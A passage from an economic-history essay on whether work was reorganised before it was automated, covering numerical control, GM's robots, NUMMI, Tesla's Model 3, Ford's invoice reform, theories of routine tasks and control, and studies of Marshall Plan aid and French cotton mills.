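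GE also had commercial reasons to drop record-playback. It had accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment, and it sold its controls only to machine builders, so the small shops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. Holmes himself blamed the system's unfinished state and a lack of money to complete it. The visitor's remark is also ambiguous, because he may have wanted a machine that could cut whatever the drawing required, including shapes no machinist could make by hand.

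Noble reports nearly all of this himself, which makes his history more persuasive than his conclusion. He shows that many people in the industry wanted to take control away from machinists, but the Air Force needed the parts and would probably have paid for numerical control anyway. The wish for control better explains what managers did once they had the machines.

### Who programmed the machines

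Managers expected the operator only to load the metal, press a button and watch. But castings varied, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so somebody had to keep adjusting the machine. Many employers who put unskilled people on the new machines soon changed their minds.

The operators also used the controls to set their own pace, as Taylor's machinists had. In shop after shop, Noble saw feed-rate dials set to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent of the rate they wanted, so that an operator who kept his dial at 70 per cent would run at 91 per cent of that rate. Other managers locked the dials, but then the operators could not make the adjustments needed to produce good parts.

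By the late 1970s, machines with their own small computers let people edit programs on the shop floor. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could do this. If a program failed at night, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators with the same types of machine routinely changed the order of operations or rewrote whole sections of a program. A programmer then approved the new version and stored it. One programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best", though the programmers still wrote most of the programs for complicated aircraft parts.

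The two plants were similar in size and products, but Kongsberg had an unusually strong union, which had hired its own computer researchers and won a say in new technology. The comparison shows that operators could edit programs on the machines, but not that most employers would choose to let them.

Noble's critics thought he had generalised too much from aircraft factories. In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote that aerospace had less than a tenth of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that small job shops combined programming with cutting, which he called the opposite of deskilling. In the same exchange, James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired the history but thought Noble overstated how far automation deskilled workers.

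Maryellen Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, surveyed American plants of various sizes and found that white-collar and blue-collar workers often shared control of programming. She rejected both the view that managers were strictly following Taylor's principles and the view that they had abandoned them.

Her next article, *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers in 21 industries. Small plants that belonged to small firms were the most likely to let blue-collar workers program, even after she allowed for differences in technology and products. This supports Kuttner's account of job shops. It also means that numerical control gave machinists the most new responsibility in small shops, which its designers had ignored because they were designing for the Air Force's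 largest contractors. The answers came from managers, who may have described their own plants too favourably.

Programming is now an ordinary part of the operator's job. *Computer Numerically Controlled Tool Operators*, an entry in the US government's occupational database, O*NET, lists changing faulty programs and writing simple ones among the core tasks.

Automating the cutting therefore did not require machinists to lose their autonomy, although many did. Numerical control required someone to specify the tool's full path before the cut. Whether that person worked in an office or at the machine depended on the size of the firm, the union and what managers wanted. Machinists who kept their autonomy could still lose their jobs. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, which covers 1970 to 2010, finds that the industries most exposed to computer-controlled tools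 raised output per worker and cut production jobs, though union members were shielded from the losses.

### A performance or a set of rules

Record-playback captured a machinist's skill by recording him at work, while numerical control captured it in written rules. The same difference comes up when companies record workers to train AI. Peaslee noticed that a recording included things the machinist did without thinking, such as small corrections as the tool wore down. The machinist did not have to explain these corrections, but the tape would repeat them on the next part whether or not the new tool wore in the same way. If the designer moved a hole, someone had to make at least part of the piece again to update the recording.

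With numerical control, the programmer could move a hole by changing a few numbers, and could specify shapes that nobody had cut by hand. But he had to know what instructions to write. Most of the MIT team were control engineers and mathematicians who had never worked as machinists, and they had assumed they could easily reproduce a machinist's skill. They soon found that preparing the tape was harder than building the machine.

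## Robots at General Motors, Toyota and Tesla, 1961 to 2018

The first industrial robot worked much like General Electric's machine for repeating a machinist's recorded movements, which had found hardly any buyers. General Motors (GM) installed the robot in 1961 at a plant in Trenton, New Jersey, that made door handles, gearshift knobs and other car fittings. The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961* describes a hydraulic arm that unloaded a die-casting press, a machine that forces molten metal into a mould. The arm followed step-by-step commands stored on a magnetic drum, according to Assembly Magazine. To teach it a job, someone moved the arm to each position in turn and recorded that position.

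The Unimate could not see or feel a casting. It went to the recorded position and closed its gripper, so it missed a casting that lay two inches to the left. The press suited it because the mould held every casting in the same place at the end of each cycle. The press had already made the job regular, as the older spinning mule had done for Richard Roberts. Where parts arrived jumbled in bins, somebody had to lay them out before a robot could pick them up, much as Gilbreth's labourers had arranged bricks for the bricklayer.

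*GM's Hardware*, from the University of Texas, notes that by the 1980s some robots had a basic sense of touch and sight. Robots were also easier to adapt than transfer machines, because engineers could give a robot a new job by changing its program.

### General Motors spends $42 billion

In 1979 a small Japanese car cost $1,500 less to make than a similar American one. Many American executives attributed this to wages and concluded that they needed more machines. Roger Smith, who became GM's chairman in 1981, went furthest. According to a University of Texas history based mostly on business magazines of the time, GM spent $42 billion between 1980 and 1987 on re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones. Much of this must have gone on buildings and ordinary machinery rather than robots.

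The Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985 at a cost of $500 million. It had 260 robots and 50 driverless trucks that followed cables under the floor, according to the University of Texas's *GM's Plants*. The analyst Maryann Keller, cited in IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (1991), saw painting robots spray each other instead of the cars. Production lines stopped for hours while technicians looked for software faults. The University of Texas's *Results* adds that robots smashed cars, the trucks kept breaking down, and the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read.

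Some of these were failures of coordination. If the computer has the wrong record of which car is at a station, a robot that works perfectly will still fit the wrong part. GM had to coordinate only one robot with one press at Trenton, but at Hamtramck it introduced hundreds of machines at once, all depending on the same records.

By late 1986 GM was delaying, cutting or cancelling several of its most advanced projects, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported. Ford and Chrysler had been close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s and could not afford to automate as fast as GM. The University of Texas' *Ford's Approach* argues that this helped them, because they automated step by step and avoided GM's troubles.

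Faults per car at Hamtramck fell by 73 per cent between 1986 and 1991, though the comparison starts from a chaotic period. The plant's manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology made it more efficient, but he gave most of the credit to involving the workers. He was, however, speaking for a plant that had just won an award.

### An old plant under Toyota's management

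GM closed its factory in Fremont, California, in 1982. About a quarter of the workers had been absent on a typical day, and the union had more than 700 unresolved grievances. In 1984 the factory reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota, which designed the cars and ran the plant. About 85 per cent of the hourly workers NUMMI hired had worked for GM at Fremont, and so had all the union's leaders.

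*The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) calls NUMMI a relatively "low tech" plant. Mark Hogan, GM's senior manager there, estimated that it was 10 to 20 per cent less automated than GM's typical compact-car plant. It still had 170 robots in its body shop, so it was low tech only compared with a plant like Hamtramck. Within two years it was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and absenteeism averaged 2.5 per cent.

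John Krafcik, an MIT researcher who had been a quality engineer at NUMMI, compared that plant with a GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and a Toyota plant in Takaoka, Japan. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) reported the results.

| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per car | 31 | 19 | 16 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 135 | 45 | 45 |
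| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

NUMMI matched Toyota's quality with workers whom GM had laid off, so Toyota's lead cannot have depended entirely on Japanese workers. But NUMMI had other advantages over Framingham. Its main car, the Chevrolet Nova, was a renamed Toyota Corolla, and Toyota was already building that design in Japan and had worked out most of the problems. The workers also had reason to fear for their jobs, because 40 per cent of those laid off at Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983. And Framingham was a poor choice to represent GM, because it was the worst American-owned plant in the MIT team's later survey.

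Efficiency did not make NUMMI profitable either. The Nova sold slowly, the plant ran at less than 60 per cent of capacity in 1988, and it had still not broken even in 1991.

### Did lean plants get more out of their robots?

In 1989 and 1990 the MIT researchers collected data from 70 assembly plants around the world. MacDuffie and Pil explain in *The International Assembly Plant Study* how they made the plants comparable. They counted the hours of everyone in the plant, including managers, but only for a standard list of activities, and adjusted for car size, optional equipment and absenteeism. They measured defects with a survey of people who had owned their cars for three months, counting only the faults that an assembly plant could control.

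Japanese plants in Japan averaged 16.8 hours per car, American plants in North America 24.9, and European plants in Europe 35.3. Times also varied widely within each group. The slowest Japanese plant took 25.9 hours, longer than the American average.

The study's main weakness was that the researchers had no good measure of how easy a car was to assemble. *The Machine That Changed the World* had used carmakers' reputations for this, which MacDuffie and Pil considered "hardly valid" as evidence about a particular car at a particular plant. Some of the gap between plants may therefore reflect the design of the cars rather than how the factories organised their work.

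In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing* (1992), MacDuffie and Krafcik used the survey to test whether automation worked better in "lean" plants, which kept small stocks and little space for repairs, and trained their workers to solve problems in teams. The other plants followed traditional mass production, with large stocks and narrow jobs. MacDuffie and Krafcik split each group by whether the plant had automated more or less than the average, which was 24 per cent of production steps.

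| | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours, 104 defects | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours, 73 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded that lean production was "a necessary condition" for using high levels of automation effectively, but their averages do not show this, because automation went with similarly better results in both mass-production and lean plants. Among mass-production plants, the more automated ones took 11 fewer hours per car and had 25 fewer defects per 100 cars. Among lean plants, the differences were 13 hours and 24 defects, though these are uncertain because only a handful of lean plants were less automated.

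The best evidence for their view comes from comparing two groups of six plants. The plants with the highest productivity and quality, all Japanese-run, had automated 36 per cent of their steps and averaged 82 on a 100-point scale of lean organisation. The other six, which were fast but had many defects, had automated nearly as much, 32 per cent, but averaged 35 on the same scale.

The survey could not show which change came first, because it measured each plant only once. MacDuffie and Krafcik say, from what they observed of the industry, that the best companies set up a lean system before adding more automation. Toyota's history is consistent with this. Cusumano found in *Manufacturing Innovation* that Toyota's productivity had passed that of American carmakers as early as the 1960s, when robots were still rare.

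### First the standard, then the machine

Toyota standardised a job, removed the waste from it by hand and only then considered automating it. Hogan described a policy of perfecting small automated cells and expanding them gradually. Toyota had another reason to be careful: it kept only hours' worth of parts in stock, so an unreliable machine could quickly stop the whole plant.

Suppose a worker has 60 seconds to fit a bracket, and spends 15 of them walking to a bin and 10 turning the bracket the right way round. A robot that took over the job unchanged would have to travel to the bin, find a bracket and turn it. If the team moves the bin next to the line and the supplier packs the brackets the right way round, the job takes 35 seconds and a much simpler machine can do it. The company may also find that the remaining work is too small to justify a machine.

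At NUMMI the workers did most of this analysis themselves. Bill Borton, who managed the stamping department, described the procedure to Adler:

1. Members of a team time each other with a stopwatch. Nobody may run, because the pace has to be one that people can keep up.
2. They pick the best performance, break it into small parts and look for ways to improve each one.
3. The team leader compares the result with the best method on the other shift.
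4. Everybody on both shifts then follows the agreed method until somebody proposes a better one.

Borton called this "the intelligent interpretation and application of Taylor's time and motion studies". Taylor had also wanted to combine the best motions of several workers into one standard method, but he wanted managers to do it. The old Fremont plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to set methods and times, while NUMMI had none.

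NUMMI gave workers as a group more say over the method, but each worker probably had less autonomy than before. Joel Smith, a union official, recalled that in most American plants the engineer designed a job on paper, the foreman changed it, and the worker pretended to follow the foreman's version whenever the foreman walked past. At NUMMI, workers had to follow the standard to the second. Their role in setting the method was partly a concession to American distrust of engineers and supervisors. At Toyota's plants in Japan, the team leader usually did the analysis.

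Like Taylor's machinists, NUMMI's workers had a reason to hide how fast they could work, since a team that saved enough time might make one of its members redundant. The company therefore promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake. When sales fell in 1987, it kept 264 workers it did not need and trained them or put them on improvement projects. Its suggestion scheme paid about $70 for an idea that saved $50,000 a year in labour and about $1,100 for one that saved the same amount in materials.

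Workers' ideas also raised the output of existing machines. One of NUMMI's stamping lines made 240 pieces an hour in 1985 and close to 400 two years later, and Borton credited more than 90 per cent of the increase to training and workers' suggestions.

Toyota's workers could also pull a cord to call the team leader when they spotted a problem, and the line stopped if they could not fix it in time. At the old Fremont plant, the most important rule was never to stop the line, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*. BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Kentucky pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant pulled it twice. Finding faults this way is useful preparation for automation, because simple robots, unlike people, cannot work around a badly fitting part.

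### Fifty-seven seconds in every minute

NUMMI's workers agreed that they worked harder than they had for GM. GM's engineers at Fremont had designed jobs to keep an experienced worker busy for about 45 seconds of each minute, while NUMMI's norm was about 57 seconds.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. By Krafcik's adjusted figures, the old Fremont plant used 24.2 hours of hourly workers' time per car in 1978, and NUMMI used 16.3 in 1986. If Fremont's workers had been busy for 57 seconds a minute instead of 45, they would have needed

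24.2 × 45 ÷ 57 = 19.1 hours

On this estimate, busier workers would account for 5.1 of the 7.9 hours saved, or nearly two thirds. The true share is uncertain because many hourly workers did not work on the line and the norms do not measure what people did. But the calculation suggests that much of NUMMI's gain came from filling idle time rather than reducing the work in each car.

Two union critics, Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, called the system "management by stress". Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, told Adler that he would not report spare seconds because managers would only fill them with more work. Another worker, Lamar Huntzinger, complained that the standards often left out tasks such as getting parts from a bin or replacing a broken tool, so he had to rush to keep up. Bob Silva, a team leader, said that young workers on the night shift set a pace that older men could not match.

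*The Machine That Changed the World* answers that lean production replaces mind-numbing stress with a "creative tension", because workers have ways to solve the problems they meet. Some of NUMMI's workers agreed. Ted Holman, a team leader, said he worked harder than at GM but went home less tired, because he no longer rushed to build up a stock of parts so he could take a break. In the company's own surveys, the share of satisfied workers rose from about 80 per cent to more than 90.

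Adler sought out critics through the union's opposition group, which makes his account more balanced than the company's surveys, but he listed only 16 interviewees, five of them managers, from a workforce of thousands. He found that even the critics preferred NUMMI to the old Fremont plant and mostly objected to how managers ran the system rather than to the system itself.

### Ford stops asking for invoices

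Office managers faced a similar choice between speeding up a task and removing it. In the early 1980s Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. Its managers thought better procedures and new computers could cut the number by about 20 per cent. Then they learned that Mazda did this work with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they decided Ford's department was five times as big as it should be.

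*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how Ford's clerks had to match 14 items of information across three documents before Ford could pay a supplier. The documents were a copy of the purchase order, a document from the dock where the goods arrived and the supplier's invoice. The clerks spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed.

Rather than use a computer to investigate these cases faster, Ford told its suppliers to stop sending invoices. The purchasing department now entered each order in a database, and the clerk at the dock checked the database when the goods arrived. He sent the goods back if he found no matching order. Once he accepted a delivery, the computer matched three items and prepared the cheque. Ford saved more by eliminating most of the matching than by automating the rest.

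Hammer reported that Ford cut its staff by 75 per cent where it had introduced the new process. Yu (2026), in *Ford Got Automation Right in the 1980s*, retells the story for managers now adopting AI and says the department shrank to 125 people, but Hammer did not say that Ford had introduced the process everywhere. He also gave no figure for the extra work at the docks. Hammer had an interest in such stories because, according to strategy+business, he and his colleagues collected them and built a consulting practice on them.

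Hammer's other main example reversed the division of labour. At Mutual Benefit Life, an insurance application had passed through as many as 30 steps and 19 people, and usually took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to a single "case manager", who used a computer system with built-in expert advice and asked a specialist for help only with difficult cases. The average turnaround fell to two to five days. The computer let the company recombine a divided job, whereas in the pin workshop the machine came after the job had been divided.

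### Tesla puts people back on the line

Before Tesla began making its Model 3 in 2017, it simplified the car far more than most carmakers would. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, blamed an earlier model's troubles on too much complexity. Fortune (2017) reported that the first Model 3 buyers could choose only the colour and wheel size. All Model 3s used one body frame, compared with more than 80 versions for the Model S. Tesla also said that its final assembly line had fewer than 50 steps, about 70 per cent fewer than usual.

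Even so, Tesla fell far short of its target of 5,000 Model 3s a week. The most it had made in a week by mid-April 2018 was 2,270. That month Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). Tesla had standardised its product thoroughly, but that was clearly not enough to make the automation work.

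Tesla's retreat from automation was narrower than Musk's remark suggests. In a letter to shareholders that May, Tesla (2018) admitted to "too much automation too quickly" and said it had brought back manual or partly manual work in parts of the battery-module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of final assembly. The battery-module line had been the main bottleneck for months, and Tesla had largely cleared it by adding several semi-automated lines. Robots still did the welding and installed the seats and wheels, and Tesla called the changes temporary. The company had an interest in reassuring investors, but the changes it listed show that the trouble was concentrated in a few tasks.

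One of those tasks was placing fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs. Musk told investors that "we automated some pretty silly things", and Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018) cites the robot that placed the mats as an example. He said machines were bad at picking up pieces of fluff, which people could easily do by hand. When Tesla finally tested the car without the mats, the cabin was no noisier.

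## Explanations of the sequence and tests of it, 1974 to 2026

Scholars have given three main explanations for why factories so often divided and standardised work before they automated it. The first is that a machine needs explicit rules, and standardising the work produces them. The second is that employers divided work to gain power over it, and machines then extended that power. The third is that a large market makes it worthwhile both to divide the work and to buy specialised machines.

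Only the need for rules would explain why reorganisation might have had to come before mechanisation. Control and market size look more like common causes of both, though an employer who divided the work for either reason might later have found it easier to mechanise.

### Machines and explicit rules

The best-known modern version of the first explanation, which concerns computers, comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, such as moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. They classed driving through city traffic as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules a driver follows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point in 1966, when he wrote that people know more than they can tell.

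Their model of the economy has one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1 − β) × N^β

Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing and N is non-routine labour. β, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters. Since R and C are added, a unit of computing can replace a unit of routine labour exactly, and no employer will pay more for the labour than for the computing. If the price of a unit of computing falls from $10 to $5, the wage for the same amount of routine work falls to $5. Some workers then move to non-routine tasks, which become more productive as routine work gets cheaper and firms use more of it.

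To test this, Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of what each occupation involved with American census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Labour spent on routine tasks began to fall in the 1970s, mainly in the industries that were adopting computers fastest. It had changed little in those industries in the 1960s, before computers had spread. They estimate that the shift in tasks can explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

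This is good evidence that machines take over work that follows rules, but it doesn't show that a manager has to write the rules down first. A craftsman may do a routine task from habit for years without anyone describing it. An engineer can then work out the rules while designing the machine, as Richard Roberts did for the mule spinner's work.

A footnote in the same article further weakens the link to factory reorganisation. According to the footnote, which draws on the economist Herbert Simon, engineers can often automate a task that seems to need sight or touch if they control the surroundings. A jig does this for a drill, and a firm that uses one can leave the rest of the worker's method unchanged.

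The most serious objection is that some machines do not need rules that anyone can state. In 2014 Autor described computer scientists' attempts to get round Polanyi's limit with machines that learn from human examples and infer the rules people follow unknowingly. Such machines now drive taxis through city traffic and read handwriting, both examples of non-routine work in the 2003 article. General Electric's record-playback system had avoided written rules in a much cruder way in the 1940s.

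The theory fits older factory machinery better, because nearly all of it followed a fixed pattern. Somebody had to specify the machine's actions, but they did not have to be the same as the worker's.

### Power over the work

Harry Braverman revived Marx's analysis of factory work in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that employers' basic problem is that they buy workers' time rather than a set amount of work. In his solution, as summarised by Qin and Cheon (2026) in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, managers take over the planning and leave each worker with a few small steps, which makes the work easier to supervise and the worker cheaper to replace. Braverman saw Taylor's system as the clearest example of this.

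His critics replied that he had romanticised craft work and treated workers as passive. For example, the sociologist Michael Burawoy found that machine-shop workers enjoyed the game of beating their piece-rate quotas, so managers did not have to force all the effort out of them. Few factories, moreover, ever fully adopted Taylor's system.

The economist Stephen Marglin applied a similar argument to a much earlier period in *What Do Bosses Do?*, also from 1974. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, sets out Marglin's case and the reply to it. Marglin thought that bosses gained control in two steps. Under the putting-out system, merchants supplied materials to people who worked at home and gave each of them only part of the job, so none of them could make and sell the whole product. Factory owners then brought the workers under one roof and supervised them. Marglin argued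 that each step only had to give the boss a bigger share, even if it did not produce more from the same labour and materials.

The historian David Landes answered in 1986 that employers divided work because it was cheaper. An eighteenth-century account that Berg quotes makes it possible to check this for one job. In Birmingham, a man who stamped metal buttons earned 14d. to 18d. a day. When a child, paid 1d. or 2d., placed and removed the buttons, the man could stamp at least twice as many. Taking the middle of each range, the labour cost of the buttons he used to make in a day fell from 16d. to

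(16 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 8.75d.

This is a saving of 45 per cent, and a workshop that ignored it would have struggled to compete. But two people were now making twice as many buttons, so if we take "twice" literally, output per person had not risen and the whole saving came from the child's low wage. Dividing the work did cut costs, as Landes said, but Marglin was right that lower costs do not prove that people were producing more. Berg adds that employers valued children's nimble fingers but did not pay for them as a skill.

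Workshops in the United States also changed whom they hired before they had much machinery. Sokoloff (1984), in *Was the Transition from the Artisanal Shop to the Non-mechanized Factory*, found that the average hat-making firm in the Northeast grew from 8 workers in 1820 to 17 in 1850. In 1850, women and children made up about 7 per cent of the workforce in the smallest boot and shoe firms and 40 per cent in those with more than 15 workers. Sokoloff took this as a sign that the larger firms had divided the work more finely.

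Landes argued that factories succeeded because of machinery, and that without machines and engines they could not have competed with cheap work done at home. The water frame, Richard Arkwright's spinning machine of 1769, complicates this argument because people could have used it at home. The original was small and worked by a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well. But Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. A historian whom Berg quotes suspects that Arkwright feared losing control of his patent if people could build copies in their cottages.

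So the inventor's interests helped to make this a factory machine. But the control involved was over a patent, so we learn little from it about whether owners had to control the spinners before anyone could mechanise their work. Tinel (2013), in *Why and How Do Capitalists Divide Labour*, argues that Marx and Babbage had avoided some of the weaknesses in Marglin's explanation. Babbage thought the saving in wages was reason enough to divide the work.

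The control explanation is more convincing about why employers wanted certain changes than about why they could make them. Noble's history of numerical control showed the same problem, since many managers disliked depending on machinists but the Air Force paid for the machines.

### What a large market pays for

In 1986 the economist Axel Leijonhufvud explained the effect of scale with the example of a workshop. Suppose five craftsmen each make the whole of a product, which takes five operations with five different tools. The shop needs 25 tools, and at any moment 20 of them are idle. If each craftsman does one operation all day, the shop needs only five tools, all of them are in use, and the owner can afford better ones.

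The owner may also want a special machine for the third operation. If the machine can keep up with four teams, it will be idle three quarters of the time in a shop with only one. If he can sell four times as much, he needs more men for the other operations, but not another machine. The bigger market has made both the division of labour and the machine worth paying for.

Customer demand matters too. Edward Ames and Nathan Rosenberg argued in the 1960s that it helped explain why Britain was slow to adopt American gun-making machinery. Many British buyers wanted sporting guns made to their own taste, and gunmakers had plenty of skilled men to make them. The machinery suited the army better, which wanted large numbers of identical rifles and equipped its Enfield factory with American machines in the 1850s.

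In *The Coevolution of Technology and Organization in the Transition to the Factory*, Langlois (1996) argues that a larger market allows a finer division of labour and also lets a firm spread the cost of machinery and of learning new routines over more goods. He thinks the second effect did more to create the factory. He also repeats Leijonhufvud's question: if factories existed because everyone had to share one big engine, why did they survive once small electric motors were available?

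Scale is the natural candidate for a common cause of reorganisation and automation, and it explains much of what happened at Ford and in Detroit's engine plants. One difficulty is that a machine may come first and make goods so cheaply that its owner then has to find a mass market for them.

### Cigarettes, bottles and soda

This is roughly what happened with cigarettes. In the early 1880s, workers rolled them by hand, and a good roller made about 3,000 a day. In 1881, James Bonsack of Virginia patented a machine that produced about 120,000 a day once mechanics had made it reliable. James Duke's tobacco company adopted it in 1884, after a larger competitor had tried it and turned it down.

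At 300 working days a year, fifteen of these machines could make

15 × 120,000 × 300 = 540 million cigarettes

That is about as many as all American manufacturers made in 1880. Duke advertised heavily to sell his growing output. A market for cigarettes already existed, but it was far too small to require machines on this scale.

Before Bonsack's machine, a hand roller shaped, pasted and trimmed each cigarette himself. Other workers prepared the leaf and packed the cigarettes, but nobody had split the rolling into steps for lower-paid workers. The machine made cigarettes differently, feeding shredded tobacco onto a moving strip of paper, wrapping the paper into one long tube and cutting the tube into cigarettes.

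The materials had to be uniform, however. The paper came on a reel, in a single width. The tobacco had to be evenly shredded and neither too damp nor too dry, or it clogged the feed, whereas a hand roller could adjust to a damp batch by feel. Every cigarette was the same length and thickness, so smokers had to accept a standard product.

Bottle-making is a less clear case. Around 1900 a typical American team had three skilled men, who took turns gathering molten glass on a pipe, blowing it and finishing the neck. Boys opened and closed the iron mould and carried the bottles to the oven where they cooled slowly, so the trade had already separated simple fetching and holding from skilled work. From the 1880s, inventors built machines that blew the glass, but a man still had to gather the right amount and drop it in.

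Michael Owens of Toledo, Ohio, automated the gathering as well. On the machine he completed in 1903, each arm dipped a mould into the glass and sucked up exactly enough for one bottle. Compressed air then blew the glass into shape in a second mould. By about 1917 his machines made roughly half of America's bottles.

Gathering was one of the blower's hardest skills, because he had to judge the weight and stiffness of the glass as he turned the pipe. Owens could automate it without knowing how blowers made that judgement, because the size of the mould fixed the amount of glass, provided that the furnace kept the glass at a steady temperature and the mixture did not vary. The blowers' own iron moulds had standardised the shape of the bottle long before. The bottle blowers had one of the strongest craft unions in the country, so employers had not taken control of the work before it was automated.

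Spinning is an earlier example, although James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of the 1760s mechanised the work without automating it. The jenny let one person spin many threads at once. Berg describes how versions with 12 to 16 spindles spread through Lancashire, where women used them in their own cottages. The jenny multiplied the movements of a hand spinner, so it followed the craft more closely than Bonsack's machine did. But nobody had to divide the spinner's job or supervise her before she could use one.

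In the chemical industry, a new process could eliminate the old job. For most of the nineteenth century, manufacturers used the Leblanc process to make soda, a raw material for glass and soap. Men shovelled each batch into a furnace, raked it by hand and judged when it was ready. In the process that Ernest Solvay developed in Belgium in the 1860s, salty water containing ammonia runs down through a tower while carbon dioxide rises through it. The two react to form a solid, which workers filter off and heat to make soda.

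Nobody could have designed Solvay's tower by timing the man with the rake. The plant had to keep the strength of the solution, the temperature and the rate of flow constant. Solvay took years to get these right, and chemists still had to test samples once the plant was running. Like Evans's flour mill, the plant also had the advantage of handling a material that flows.

These cases are enough to reject the claim that employers always had to divide a craft, or take control of it, before a machine could replace it. They are not typical, since people remember them for being so dramatic. But the 1899 study of hand and machine labour also counts against the claim, because two thirds of the hand tasks in it had stayed whole in the factory. A narrower version of the claim fits every one of these cases, which is that the machine needed materials or conditions that varied much less than those a craftsman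 could cope with.

### American training and American machines in Italy

Single cases can show that reorganisation was not necessary, but measuring how much it helped requires comparing firms that received only machines with firms that also received better management. An American aid programme in the 1950s created something close to this comparison in Italy.

The United States offered Italian manufacturers two kinds of help as part of the Marshall Plan, its programme to rebuild Europe after the Second World War. They could send managers on study trips to American companies, buy advanced American machines with subsidised loans, or both. Firms with 10 to 250 employees in five regions could apply. In 1952, after the firms had applied, the US government unexpectedly cut the budget and limited the help to one province in each region.

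*The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) uses the cut as a natural experiment. It compares firms that received what they had applied for with firms that had applied for the same thing but were in provinces the cut excluded. The two groups looked very similar before the cut. The data cover all 6,065 eligible firms, from five years before the programme to fifteen years after it.

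The table below gives the change in productivity compared with the unsuccessful applicants. The training figures come from *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, Giorcelli's summary of the article for Microeconomic Insights. The machine figures come from a draft, Giorcelli (2016), in which the effects of training are slightly larger than in the final version.

| Help received | Early effect | Later effect |
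|---|---|---|
| Management training | 15% after 1 year | 49% after 15 years |
| Machines | 9% after 5 years | 20% after 10 years, then no further gain |
| Both | | More than the two separate effects added together |

Training also helped firms survive. After 15 years, 90 per cent of the firms that had sent managers to America were still in business, compared with 68 per cent of those that had applied but could not take part.

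Firms that received only machines still gained, so new equipment could help a firm that had not reorganised first. Most of these gains went to firms that were already more productive than average, which suggests that badly run firms could make little use of the machines. The extra benefit from receiving both kinds of help is the best evidence in this history that reorganisation helps. But it is weaker than the other results because Giorcelli had to match firms that had chosen different kinds of help, and those firms may have differed in ways she could not observe.

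The study also bears on the common-cause explanation. The budget cut did not depend on how much a firm could sell or how badly its owner wanted to control the workers. Yet in the draft, the trained firms' investment rose by 43.5 per cent over the next 15 years and their capital per worker by 24.4 per cent, relative to the firms that missed out. Among firms that had started with similar opportunities, better management therefore led to more machinery, partly because successful firms found it easier to borrow.

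The management trips covered factory operations, production planning, staff training and marketing. More than nine in ten of the firms adopted the new practices within three years. They began to maintain their machines regularly, keep track of orders and improve safety, and they also spent money on advertising. Giorcelli's results therefore cannot separate the effect of better workshop planning from that of better sales campaigns. The American machines could make the same output in less than half the time, but they were not necessarily automatic and may still have needed people to run them.

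A follow-up, Giorcelli's *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US*, looked at what participating firms in Britain, France, Germany and Italy had reported about the programme. The firms claimed that it had raised their productivity by 5 to 10 per cent a year. This is much weaker evidence, because firms that had just sent their managers to America had reason to call the trip a success.

### French mills that had to learn how to be factories

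In Italy the researcher could compare firms with and without new management methods. French cotton spinners around 1800 had spinning machines but no established methods to adopt, and hardly anyone in France knew how to organise a factory around the machines.

Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2024) collected records of individual plants from French archives for *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*. They compared cotton spinning with paper-making and metalworking around 1800 and in the 1840s. All three industries adopted new technology between those dates. Paper mills and ironworks had been factories for centuries because they needed water power and expensive equipment, so they could fit the new technology into plants they already knew how to run. Cotton spinners had to move the work from people's homes into factories.

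| Industry | Rise in plant productivity | Where the rise came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning | 82% | Mainly the disappearance of the worst plants |
| Metalworking | 68% | Plants at all levels |
| Paper-making | 33% | Plants at all levels |

The cotton mills' 82 per cent gain came after they had mechanised, so it leaves out the first gain from replacing hand spinning. It is also not far above the 68 per cent in metalworking. Cotton was unusual in how many very bad mills it had at the start and how few of them were left by 1840. Most of the bad mills had closed rather than improved, and better ones had opened.

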